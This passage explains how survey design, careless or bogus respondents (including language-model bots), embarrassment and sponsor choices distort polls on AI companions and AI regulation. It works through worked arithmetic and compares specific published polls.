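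The near-unanimous view about children hardly changes, while the minority view shrinks by between a quarter and more than half. Claims such as "one in four people believes" are therefore the most vulnerable to this bias. In Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026), 24.9% of Japanese respondents thought that more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65.1% did not. If the pollsters asked people to agree or disagree, and 8% agreed with anything, the figure for the rest would be 18%.

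YouGov's survey of 9,912 people in six countries for Star X Gen is harder to assess, because neither company appears to have published the questionnaire. The news agency AFP reported the results on 1 June 2026, in an article carried by Dawn, and paraphrased the questions. One was whether "AI intimacy companions" would improve happiness through emotional support, and another was the same question about deeper connection and sexual wellbeing. A third was whether people would consider using an "AI intimacy doll", and 17% said they would while 59% said they would not. AFP also mentioned people who "disagreed" that such dolls could provide a sense of love, which suggests that at least this question was a statement to agree or disagree with.

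AFP reported only the share who expected an improvement, so readers can't tell whether the others expected harm, expected no effect or didn't know. If the happiness questions were also agree-or-disagree statements, the 48% of 18-to-24-year-olds who were hopeful about emotional support would fall to about 43% after an 8% correction and 38% after a 16% correction.

The survey's results differed widely between countries. On connection and sexual wellbeing, 50% expected an improvement in Indonesia, 34% in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain. YouGov described "a profound ideological split" between Western and Asian markets. Part of such a split could come from differences in how readily people agree with statements. If 20% of people in each of two countries really expected an improvement, but 5% agreed with everything in one country and 25% did in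 the other, the poll would show 24% and 40%.

Acquiescence is unlikely to explain the whole range, however. For Indonesians to hold the same opinion as the British, 9% of whom agreed, about 45% of Indonesians would have to agree with any statement. The largest gaps in Hill and Roberts' experiments were between 40 and 50 points, including one of 43 points among Chinese respondents asked whether Barack Obama was born abroad. So acquiescence would have to be close to its most extreme in Indonesia and absent in Britain. The difference between Indonesia and Britain is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks, while the 5-point difference between the United States and Germany could easily come from response habits. Differences between age groups call for the same caution, since younger people in Hill and Roberts' surveys were more likely to agree.

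### Reversed pairs

Hill and Roberts recommend a split-ballot experiment, in which some respondents see a statement and others see its opposite. If acquiescence inflates agreement with both versions equally, the pollster can cancel it by averaging the share who agree with the original and the share who disagree with its opposite. For the AIMS pair, that average is (71 + 63)/2, or 67%.

Splitting the sample this way doesn't make the average less precise. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly split, its margin of error is about 3 points, the same as for one question put to all 1,000. The estimate of the bias has a larger margin of error, about 6 points, so a poll of this size would only just detect an effect as large as the one in AIMS.

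Critics object that reversed statements confuse people and add an error of their own. To express support for regulation through the second AIMS statement, a person had to disagree with opposing something that slows something down. The two statements differed by one word, and respondents met them in a survey of 111 questions. Suppose nobody acquiesced, 71% truly supported regulation, and some people read "oppose" as "support". Supporters who misread would agree by mistake, and opponents who misread would disagree by mistake. If m is the share who misread, then

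0.29 + m × (0.71 − 0.29) = 0.37

and m is 19%. Careless reading by about one person in five would thus produce the whole 108% without any acquiescence. The right answer would be the uncorrected 71%, and averaging the pair would have introduced an error of 4 points.

One in five is a high rate of misreading, so both effects probably contribute. Either way, support lies between about 65% and 71%. For rare beliefs, misreading has the opposite effect and can hide acquiescence. A person who misses the "not" in "AI companions are not conscious" and answers "disagree" is counted as believing that they are conscious, which makes answers to the two versions look more consistent than they are.

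Careful wording reduces the problem. Hill and Roberts admit that negating a statement was not always simple, though their conclusions held when they kept only the unambiguous pairs of statements. Braun warns against questions that begin "don't you agree", because both "yes" and "no" can mean either agreement or disagreement. Replacing the negative with a plain opposite, such as "AI companies should be free to develop AI as fast as they like", makes the statement easier to read. But it also makes a different claim, so a difference in how people answer the two statements may reflect their real opinions.

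### Asking without a statement

The more reliable remedy is to have people choose between specific answers instead of asking whether they agree. For example, "Over the next ten years, will AI companions make people happier, make them less happy, or make no difference?" covers the same topic as the six-country item but can't be answered with "yes." *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, a study of agree–disagree scales, found that political scientists often overlook people's tendency to agree with statements when they measure attitudes such as populism and sexism.

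Verasight (2026) asked 1,000 US adults how likely they were to consider AI as a romantic partner, and offered degrees of likelihood as answers instead of "agree" or "disagree". Of these, 87.6% answered "not likely at all", 4.8% "somewhat unlikely", 1.6% "somewhat likely", 4.1% "likely" and 2.0% "very likely". This format can also distort results. The scale has three degrees of "likely" and only two of "unlikely", so a respondent who clicks at random has a 60% chance of counting as open to an AI partner.

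Polls can also make people choose from a list. YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low* asked potential users which single type of AI companion interested them most. Of these, 52% chose an assistant for daily tasks, 10% a friend for casual conversation, and 2% a romantic partner. The published shares add up to 128%, so some people may have been able to pick more than one. Asking for a first preference is a poor way to measure how many people find romantic relationships with AI acceptable, because the 2% leaves out anyone who would happily try an AI partner but would rather have help with daily tasks.

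Asking people to choose between two opposing statements, as Rainie and Anderson did in their question on human purpose, also keeps the tendency to agree (acquiescence) from favoring one answer, though it pushes people with mixed views to pick a side. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, softens the choice by asking respondents first which of two opposing claims is more likely to be true, and then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts expect this to work better than the usual formats, though they think some acquiescence may remain in the second step.

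## Who answers, and how rare behaviour is overcounted

People can give false answers even to a clearly worded question. Some click through a survey for the payment without reading it, and some who have an AI partner won't admit it. When very few people do the thing a pollster asks about, careless "yes" answers can outnumber the true ones. This makes the smallest percentages in a poll the least reliable, and estimates of romance with AI are among the smallest. Most surveys about AI recruit online without random sampling, and careless answers are most common in surveys of this kind.

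### The arithmetic of rare answers

Let p be the true share of people who have an AI partner, m the share of those people who deny it, and f the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes (the false-positive rate). Then

reported share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose 10 people in a sample of 1,000 have an AI partner, a true rate of 1%. All 10 say so, but 4% of the other 990 say yes by mistake, which adds about 40 false answers. The poll result is then about 5%, and four in five of the people who said yes have no AI partner.

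The same 4% of careless answers does much less damage to a common behaviour:

| True share | Reported, if nobody denies it | False answers among the "yes" answers | Reported, if a fifth deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 80% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 43% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 14% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 4% | 42.0% |

Denial, by contrast, has a larger effect on common behaviour. It takes 10 points off a 50% figure and almost nothing off a 1% figure. The two errors cancel when p equals f/(f + m), which is about 17% in this example, and the poll overcounts any behaviour rarer than that.

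The margin of error doesn't reveal this overcount. For a result of 5% from 1,000 people it is about 1.4 points, so the pollster would report a range of 3.6% to 6.4%, well above the true 1%. Answers to follow-up questions are even less reliable. If the pollster asks the 50 people who said yes whether their AI partner has made them happier, 40 of the answers come from people who don't have one.

### Astronauts and submarine captains

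Pew has measured f by asking about things that almost nobody has done. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on 11,114 US adults who took an opt-in survey in November 2024. Of these, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 9% said they had received money in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Another 10% said they had been to the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

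So the false-positive rate on a yes-or-no question in this sample was between 6% and 10%. At 8%, something that 1% of people actually do would appear in the results as about 9%.

The problem is worst among people who say they are young. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports a 2022 test in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, against 2% of everyone else. Pew does not conclude that young or Hispanic people are careless, because people who answer surveys dishonestly tend to claim to belong to these groups, perhaps to get past screening questions. This matters for polls on AI companions, since most of the striking headlines are about young adults.

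A false finding of this kind made international news in December 2023, when an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew put the same statement to its randomly recruited panel a month later, and 3% of under-30s agreed. If 3% is right, about 18% of the other young respondents in the first poll must have said they agreed when they didn't. Some of them may have done so because people tend to agree with statements put to them, rather than out of dishonesty.

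Opt-in panels vary a good deal, however. Elon's poll used YouGov's panel, and its figure for companionship when lonely was 5.4% of online adults, against 4% of all adults in Pew's random sample. If the two items measured the same thing, a false-positive rate of about 1.5% would explain the whole gap. But YouGov has had failures too. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) describes a study of British churchgoing that YouGov ran for the Bible Society in 2024, which seemed to show a religious revival among the young. YouGov later admitted that it had not switched on some of its quality controls, and that fraudulent respondents in the groups the study emphasised had moved the key result by a few percentage points.

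Some screening methods help, but others don't. Mercer counted how many people said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, which hardly any honest person would do. The share was 7% before screening and 1% after Pew removed everyone who had failed a trap question. A commercial screening service cut it to 2%, but flagged nearly half of the sample. Matching names and addresses to voter records raised it to 12%, because the people who refused to give their details were mostly honest respondents who wanted privacy. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, from the survey research firm SSRS, proposes running a random sample beside the opt-in one and using it to spot bad data.

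Random samples have a different weakness, because most people refuse to take part. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the cumulative response rate for its February survey was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. If people who use chatbots for company were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, a true share of 4% would appear as 7.7%, and if they were half as likely, it would appear as 2%. Weighting by age and education would correct only part of this error. Still, a random sample would have to be very lopsided to distort a 1% figure as much as an 8% false-positive rate does.

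### Estimates of romance with AI

The lowest estimate comes from a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults under 40, reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *AI and Relationships* (2024). Fewer than 1% had an AI romantic partner, and 7% were open to the idea, including those who already had one. A few months later the same institute, which promotes marriage and family life, reported in *Counterfeit Connections* that 19% of US adults, and 31% of young men, had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since someone who tried such a chatbot once out of curiosity counts toward the 19% but has no AI partner.

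Other estimates lie in between. Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans with internet access in July 2026, and 11% said they had had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot. In a Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation and the Harvard Business Review, one in ten people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and also reports a survey of young adults with human partners, 15% of whom often chatted with an AI romantic companion. The Gallup poll seems to be the one that *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates to October 2025, with nearly 2,500 respondents. Gizmodo cites a figure of 16% from the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute for adults who have interacted with AI as a romantic companion.

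The highest figure for adults, 28%, comes from the counselling practice in Dallas, in Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance*.

| Source | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, 2024 | 2,000 US adults under 40, YouGov | Already has an AI romantic partner | Under 1% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 US adults, recruited by post, text message and online | Likely to consider AI as a romantic partner | 8% |
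| Gallup, October 2025 | About 2,500 US adults aged 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Talker Research, July 2026 | 2,000 US adults online | Has ever had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot | 11% |
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | 2,431 US adults aged 18–30 with a human partner, Qualtrics panels | Often chats with an AI romantic companion | 15% |
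| Match and Kinsey Institute, in Gizmodo | US adults | Has interacted with AI as a romantic companion | 16% |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | US adults | Has chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner | 19% |
| Vantage Point | 1,012 US adults, SurveyMonkey | Has at least one "intimate or romantic relationship" with an AI | 28% |

The results would be inconsistent if these questions all measured the same behaviour. Fewer people should have a relationship with an AI than have ever flirted with one, yet Vantage Point's figure for relationships is two and a half times Talker Research's figure for flirting.

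Vantage Point defined an intimate relationship loosely enough to include casual sexual chat, and one participant told it, "I don't see it as a relationship". People claimed some kind of relationship with systems including Alexa, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the grammar checker Grammarly. The figure of 28.16% represents 285 people, whose answers about their human relationships are odd. Vantage Point writes that participants could choose several of eleven descriptions, but the published shares add up to exactly 100%, as if each person had chosen one. If so, 34 were in a committed relationship with more than one person and only 25 were married or in a similar long-term relationship, although about half of American adults are married. Each description got between 12 and 34 people. Random clicking would have given each about 26, with a slightly narrower spread than that. Careless answers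 would produce much the same pattern, though people with AI partners may also be an unusual group.

False positives at the rates Pew found can't explain the whole 28%. Solving the formula for p, with nobody denying anything, gives

p = (reported share − f)/(1 − f)

Even if f were 10%, Vantage Point's true share would still be 20%, so the loose definition or a much higher false-positive rate must account for the rest. Vantage Point also published a margin of error of 3.08 points. Langer notes that the American Association for Public Opinion Research calls such a figure misleading for an opt-in sample.

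The same formula reduces Talker Research's 11% more sharply. With f at 6%, the true share would be about 5%, and with f at 10% it would be about 1%. The breakdown by group doesn't settle which is closer. Reported flirting with chatbots was most common in Generation Z (27%) and rarest among baby boomers (2%), and nearly twice as common among men (15%) as women (8%). Real behaviour could easily follow that pattern, but so could false answers, since Mercer's trap questions also caught far more people who said they were under 30, and caught men more often than women by 9 points. Because only 2% of baby boomers reported flirting, f was no higher than 2% among people who gave that age.

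The study by Willoughby and colleagues also has warning signs. Of their respondents, 15% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in Gallup's national surveys of young adults. The share of regular users who found it easier to talk about their feelings to an AI companion than to real people is 68% in the report's summary but 88% in a later chapter. The researchers used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", but Mercer reports that such checks miss most bogus respondents.

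Verasight's 8% measures willingness, and its five answer options allow a rough check for careless clicking. The rarest answer, "somewhat likely", got 1.6%. If careless respondents pick each of the five answers equally often, they made up at most 8% of the sample (5 × 1.6%). At that limit, they would account for 4.8 of the 7.7 points in the "likely" total, and only about 3% of the other respondents would be open to an AI partner. Questions about what people can imagine get higher numbers still. The marketing agency VML reported that 37% of Generation Z could imagine falling in love with an AI companion, a figure repeated in Axios' *Gen Z fears (and loves) AI* (2026).

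The most consistent estimates are of the share of people who say they currently have an AI partner, which was under 1% in 2024 and 1% in YouGov's April 2026 poll. Most of these answers could still be false, because if 1% of people without an AI partner wrongly said they had one, polls would find about 1% even if nobody did. The estimates are better evidence that the share is small than of how small it is.

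### Answers written by AI

Since 2025, survey researchers have also worried that some respondents are computer programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that used a language model to complete surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also never answered that it had visited the moon or been elected president, so trap questions that catch careless people would not have caught it.

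Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Fake respondents can also easily distort estimates of rare behaviours. If 4% of 1,000 genuine respondents say they have an AI companion, adding 44 fake respondents who all say yes would raise the result to 8%.

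Fraud concentrates on opt-in surveys because it can earn far more there. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Pew Research Center's head of methods estimates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in panels could make $30,000 a month. The same person could make about $22 a month from Pew's panel, which is invitation-only and sends each member fewer than two surveys a month.

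None of this shows how many AI answers real polls contain. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for them on seven platforms. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person and kept five that almost everyone passed. Only 2.4% of this group failed any of the five. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 19.6% on Qualtrics panels and 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Verasight and Qualtrics supplied two of the estimates of romance above, but the study tested only about 100 people on each, so the margins of error on their failure rates are 5 and 8 points. A person who pastes in text from elsewhere could also fail.

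At the end of the survey, respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who had failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who had passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk sample was much more approving than the people interviewed in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspect answers. Fake respondents may therefore push poll results towards approval of AI. The researchers did not test whether the same holds for questions about AI friendship.

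Other researchers think the alarm is excessive. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a panel that checks devices and past behaviour, and that Westwood demonstrated only the first. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that was probably not written by a person. At Mechanical Turk the share was 16%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* quotes Westwood objecting that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not released its detection tool.

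Both sides agree about Mechanical Turk, and both found little on Prolific, where the 6.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests was not reliably different from the rate for verified humans. The flagged answers in Prolific's study were also poor, unlike those from the chatbots that the researchers ran for comparison, which suggests that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts. For now, careless and dishonest people probably distort polls about AI companions more than AI does, but that may change. The one program that an expert built with full knowledge of Zhang and colleagues' tests was never caught. It was unprofitable because it cost $6.23 to run per survey and each survey paid $1.

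### Denial out of embarrassment

Some people with an AI partner will say that they don't have one. Among the regular users in Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about their use. Of those hiding it, 69% said it was important that their partner not find out how much they used it. But people who hide their use from a partner may still report it in an anonymous online survey, as all of these respondents did.

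People admit more in online surveys than to an interviewer. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau compared former students' answers with their university records. The former students reported embarrassing facts, such as failing grades, more accurately online than to a person on the telephone. Most polls about AI companions run online, so they already avoid some of this underreporting.

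A list experiment goes further, because no respondent has to admit the behaviour directly. The pollster gives a random half of the sample four harmless statements, such as "I own a dog", and asks only how many are true of them. The other half gets the same four plus "I have had a romantic relationship with an AI". If the first half averages 1.60 and the second 1.65, the difference of 0.05 means that about 5% have had such a relationship.

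This method loses precision. The counts typically have a standard deviation of about one item, so with 500 people in each half the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 points. Getting it down to 2 points would take more than 38,000 people in total. Careless respondents also do as much damage as before. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five, so if 8% of the sample do this, they add 4 points to the estimate, even if nobody in the sample does the thing being measured.

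Another method has each respondent toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 52% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 2 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimated share is 2/50, or 4%. For a behaviour this rare, the margin of error is about five times that of a direct question, and people who ignore the instructions can distort the estimate.

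Embarrassment seems to have a moderate effect on poll answers about most subjects. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of list experiments in 2020 and concluded that it usually shifts answers by less than 10 points, and in some areas hardly at all. The effect is even more limited for a behaviour as rare as AI romance, because few people have a relationship to deny. If 1% of people have an AI partner and half of them deny it, the poll's estimate falls by half a point. If 4% of everyone else wrongly say they have one, it rises by about four points.

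### What usage logs can check

AI companies hold records of what people type, so they can measure use without surveying anyone. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) used automated tools to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. A similar analysis that Anthropic published in June 2025 found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional in purpose, including requests for advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

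These figures can be consistent with Pew's February survey, in which 20% of chatbot users had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, because polls count people and the logs count messages or conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 100 of them talk about loneliness in one of those conversations. A poll would find that 10% of people had done so, while the logs would show 100 conversations out of 20,000, or 0.5%. If only 10 people had talked about loneliness, ten times each, the logs would still show 0.5%, but the poll would find 1%.

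In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so the share was five times as high when counted by users as when counted by messages.

Logs can still set an upper limit on the number of people:

share of people ≤ share of messages × average messages per person

In July 2025, about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each. About 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, or roughly 0.5 per person, so at most half of users could have sent one in a given week. If people who raise such a subject typically send five messages about it, the limit falls to about 10%. Pew asked whether people had ever done this, so its 20% is easily consistent with the logs.

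Vantage Point's 28% does not fit OpenAI's usage data. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so 28% of all adults would be more than half of chatbot users. If each of them sent an AI partner just ten messages a week, these would average out to about 22% of the 26 messages a typical user sends weekly. OpenAI's two closest categories add up to 2.3% of messages, or about 4% with greetings and small talk included. The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users are spread around the world and some people would talk to their AI partner elsewhere, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of at least five times.

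Chat logs also have errors. ChatGPT's records leave out Character.ai and Replika, where romance is probably more common, and Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play. OpenAI also excluded users under 18. The false-positive formula also applies to the software that sorts the conversations. If the software wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as romantic, the measured rate would be 0.1% even if no conversations were romantic.

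The best check would compare people's survey answers with their own logs, with their consent, which would measure m and f directly. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab came close in March 2025, when they surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users about how they saw the chatbot and used automated tools to analyse their conversations. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so the true number of people is probably well below the upper limit calculated from the logs.

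## How sponsors influence polls

A poll's sponsor is the organization that pays for it or decides what it asks. Sponsors often hope for a particular result, and they can affect the outcome without inventing data. They can choose the topic, word the questions, select the sample, decide what information people read before answering, choose which results to publish and write the headline.

Elections let researchers measure sponsors' influence, because the vote shows how far off each poll was. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, has estimated that the polls campaigns choose to release lean towards their own candidate by roughly four or five points. Polls about AI partners have no such check, so readers have to look for a lean by comparing polls from different sponsors.

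Respondents' wish to please the sponsor seems to explain little of sponsors' influence on polls. In 2014, Roger Tourangeau, Stanley Presser and Hanyu Sun varied the political sponsor shown to people on a survey and found little effect on who took part or how they answered. Sponsors' influence more likely comes from decisions they make before and after the interviews.

### Choosing the topic

An American dispute over who should regulate AI offers the clearest comparison, because both sides polled it within weeks. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1, but in November its supporters tried to attach a similar provision to the annual military spending bill. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. It matters for companion systems because some states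 have begun to regulate them, including California, which passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, wants one national policy. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Both hired the firm Morning Consult to poll registered voters, and the two polls were less than a month apart.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked voters about China winning the AI race, other countries moving faster, and startups struggling with conflicting state laws, but not about harm to people who use AI. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) opened with seven statements about what AI will do, five of them negative. One was that AI will worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships with each other, and 64% agreed. It later asked what people thought of Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. A fair pollster might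 ask most of these questions, but each survey could only measure the worries its sponsor had listed.

### The same policy in different words

Each survey also asked who should make the rules:

| | TechNet, 22–24 November 2025 | Tech Oversight, 17–19 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | None | President Trump recently signed an executive order restricting state AI laws |
| Answer for national rules | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence" | States should be "prohibited" from passing AI laws, so that companies don't face a patchwork |
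| Answer for state rules | "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | States "should have the ability" to pass AI laws, to address local needs |
| "Not sure" | Not offered | Offered |
| Result | 71% national, 29% states | 24% prohibit, 57% allow, 18% not sure |

TechNet's question makes people choose between one national policy and fifty state policies. It doesn't mention that a national policy might cancel laws their own state has passed, and the word "mandating" makes the state option sound burdensome. Tech Oversight's question calls much the same outcome a prohibition. It gives a reason for state laws that concerns local people and a reason against them that concerns companies. Naming Trump also encourages people to answer by party, as many did when pollsters linked politicians to the invented Public Affairs Act.

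Among people who took a side, 71% favoured the national option in one poll and 30% in the other. The executive order came between the two polls and may account for some of the 41-point gap. The gap is several times the usual effect of wording in split-ballot experiments, probably because the two questions also offered different policies.

Two other sponsors asked about it that November. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked people to choose between a single national standard and a federal minimum that states could add to (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). TechNet had left out the second option, so someone who wants national rules as a minimum could have chosen the "single national" answer in TechNet's poll and the opposing answer in Demand Progress' poll. The Institute for Family Studies asked about a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence"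 (*Poll*).

The following June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave people three choices. The group campaigns for public oversight of AI.

| Sponsor | Bar or replace state laws | Let states regulate | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress | 34% | 53%, on top of a federal minimum | 13% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 19% | 57% | 24% |
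| Tech Oversight | 24% | 57% | 18% |
| AI Policy Institute | 16% | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely | 14% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university centre with no evident stake in the dispute, used much plainer words. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asked a random sample of 1,330 adults whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead" on regulating AI. The federal government got 52% and the states 15%, while 33% were not sure. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate.

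Most Americans with a view therefore seem to want the federal government to lead without stopping the states from acting. TechNet's poll measured support for federal leadership, while its opponents' polls measured support for letting states act. Annenberg's 33% also suggests that many people had no view, which TechNet's poll couldn't show because it didn't offer "not sure" as an answer.

The alternative that a sponsor offers can affect a poll's result as much as the policy it asks about. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% would ban data centres in their area when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would when the alternative was data centres with guardrails, including worker retraining. Sponsors on either side could have run this poll honestly and used only the version of the question that suited them.

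### Information before the question

TechNet asked the same people twice whether they supported one national AI policy. In between, they read that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and rated statements about the advantages of national standards and the drawbacks of state laws. One sentence gave the opposing argument, that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. Support for the national policy rose from 71% to 75%. In TechNet's earlier *National AI Attitudes Survey* (June 2025), it rose from 71% to 76%. The arguments added only four or five points, so most of the support came in response to the original wording.

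When a poll presents facts before a single question, their effect can be harder to judge, because nobody answers the question without them. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025) told 1,016 voters that data centres had been found to raise energy bills, cause pollution and use billions in taxpayer funding without creating many jobs. It then asked about a law that "forces Big Tech, not taxpayers" to pay the data centres' true cost, and 85% supported it. YouGov's printed margin of error of 3.7 points doesn't cover the effect of the introduction, which a split-ballot experiment would have measured.

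Polls about unfamiliar subjects need to explain them first. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. Few people know what terms like "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI" mean, so respondents read a description of the first and later one of the second. Both descriptions said that the technology was controversial and mentioned benefits as well as risks. The description of superhuman AI also said that many AI researchers expect the move from expert to superhuman systems to be fast, possibly a matter of weeks.

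Respondents read that alarming forecast just before giving their opinions, but they don't seem to have accepted it uncritically. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The most persuasive argument for developing expert-level AI was curing diseases, which 83% called a good reason, while no argument against it got more than 64%.

The survey's list of policies is weaker evidence, because respondents could support conflicting policies. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the group's most popular policy, so at least a few must have supported both.

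### Choosing whom to ask

Sponsors who use large commercial panels mostly get similar samples, but they still choose which population to poll. Tech Oversight (2026) polled 866 likely voters in Jay Obernolte's California congressional district and 637 in Lori Trahan's in Massachusetts. Obernolte and Trahan are the two House members behind a preemption bill that the group opposes. The AI Policy Institute polled 3,969 likely voters in eight states, including Maine and Georgia, and called them battleground voters (*New Polling*, 2026). Such polls can be accurate about the people they cover. They are meant to show politicians what voters who could remove them think, and they mislead when quoted as national opinion.

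The sample matters more in Mercado's survey for the website that reviews AI girlfriend apps. It ran on 26 and 27 August 2026 on SurveyMonkey's panel, the same service that Vantage Point used. After quality screening removed about a fifth of the responses, 422 of the remaining people (24.7%) said they had used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend app, and half of those said they still did. Current users therefore made up 12.3% of the sample, while YouGov's April poll found that 1% of Americans had an AI partner. The questions differ, since someone can use such an app without feeling that they have a partner, but a twelvefold gap is large.

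Some careless answers seem to have survived the screening. Among current users, 96.2% would consider using such an app in the future and 80.6% said AI romance is cheating, compared with 11.7% and 44.0% of people who had never used one. Mercado presents the link between using AI partners and strict views on cheating as a discovery, but people who answered yes to everything would produce the same link. They would also help explain why the users were almost evenly split between men and women, even though Talker Research found men nearly twice as likely as women to have flirted with a chatbot.

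The site emphasises findings that suit its commercial interest, such as the finding that three in four former users would come back. But it also published results that don't help sell the apps, including that 64.6% said AI could never replace a human relationship in their life. A review site may gain more from attention than from any particular answer, and this one lets anyone use its charts for free if they credit it. Sponsors like this have a reason to prefer surprising results, whether or not those results favour the apps.

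### Publishing only the best result

A sponsor can also run several honest questions and release one. Suppose it tests five fair wordings, and the results scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 6 points. If it publishes only the most favourable, the error is the average distance between the highest of five random draws and their mean. For a normal distribution this is 1.163 standard deviations, so

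expected error = 1.163 × 6 ≈ 7 points

If the five wordings average 50%, the public will on average see 57%. The pollster would print the usual margin of error beside that figure, perhaps 3 points, but it would not account for the four unpublished results.

| Wordings tested | Average error if only the best appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 7.0 points |
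| 10 | 9.2 points |

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The average was 67%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a 6-point scatter between questions on the same topic is realistic. Some of this variation reflects real differences, because the questions described different proposals. If the institute had published only the highest result, its figure would have been 11 points above the average. It published all eight results and the range, which is much better practice than most sponsors follow.

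Even when a sponsor publishes all its results, others can quote them selectively. In Common Sense Media's May 2025 poll, 59% of voters opposed adding the ten-year ban on state AI laws to the budget bill, and 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". An opponent of the ban would be tempted to quote the 81%, though the 59% comes from a question much closer to the actual provision.

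Published polls can be biased even if nobody tests more than one wording. Suppose many groups each run one honest poll, with the same 6-point scatter, and publish it only if the result is better for them than the true figure. The published polls will be 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 points, too high on average. Averaging them doesn't remove the bias, because all the errors are in the same direction.

### Writing the headline

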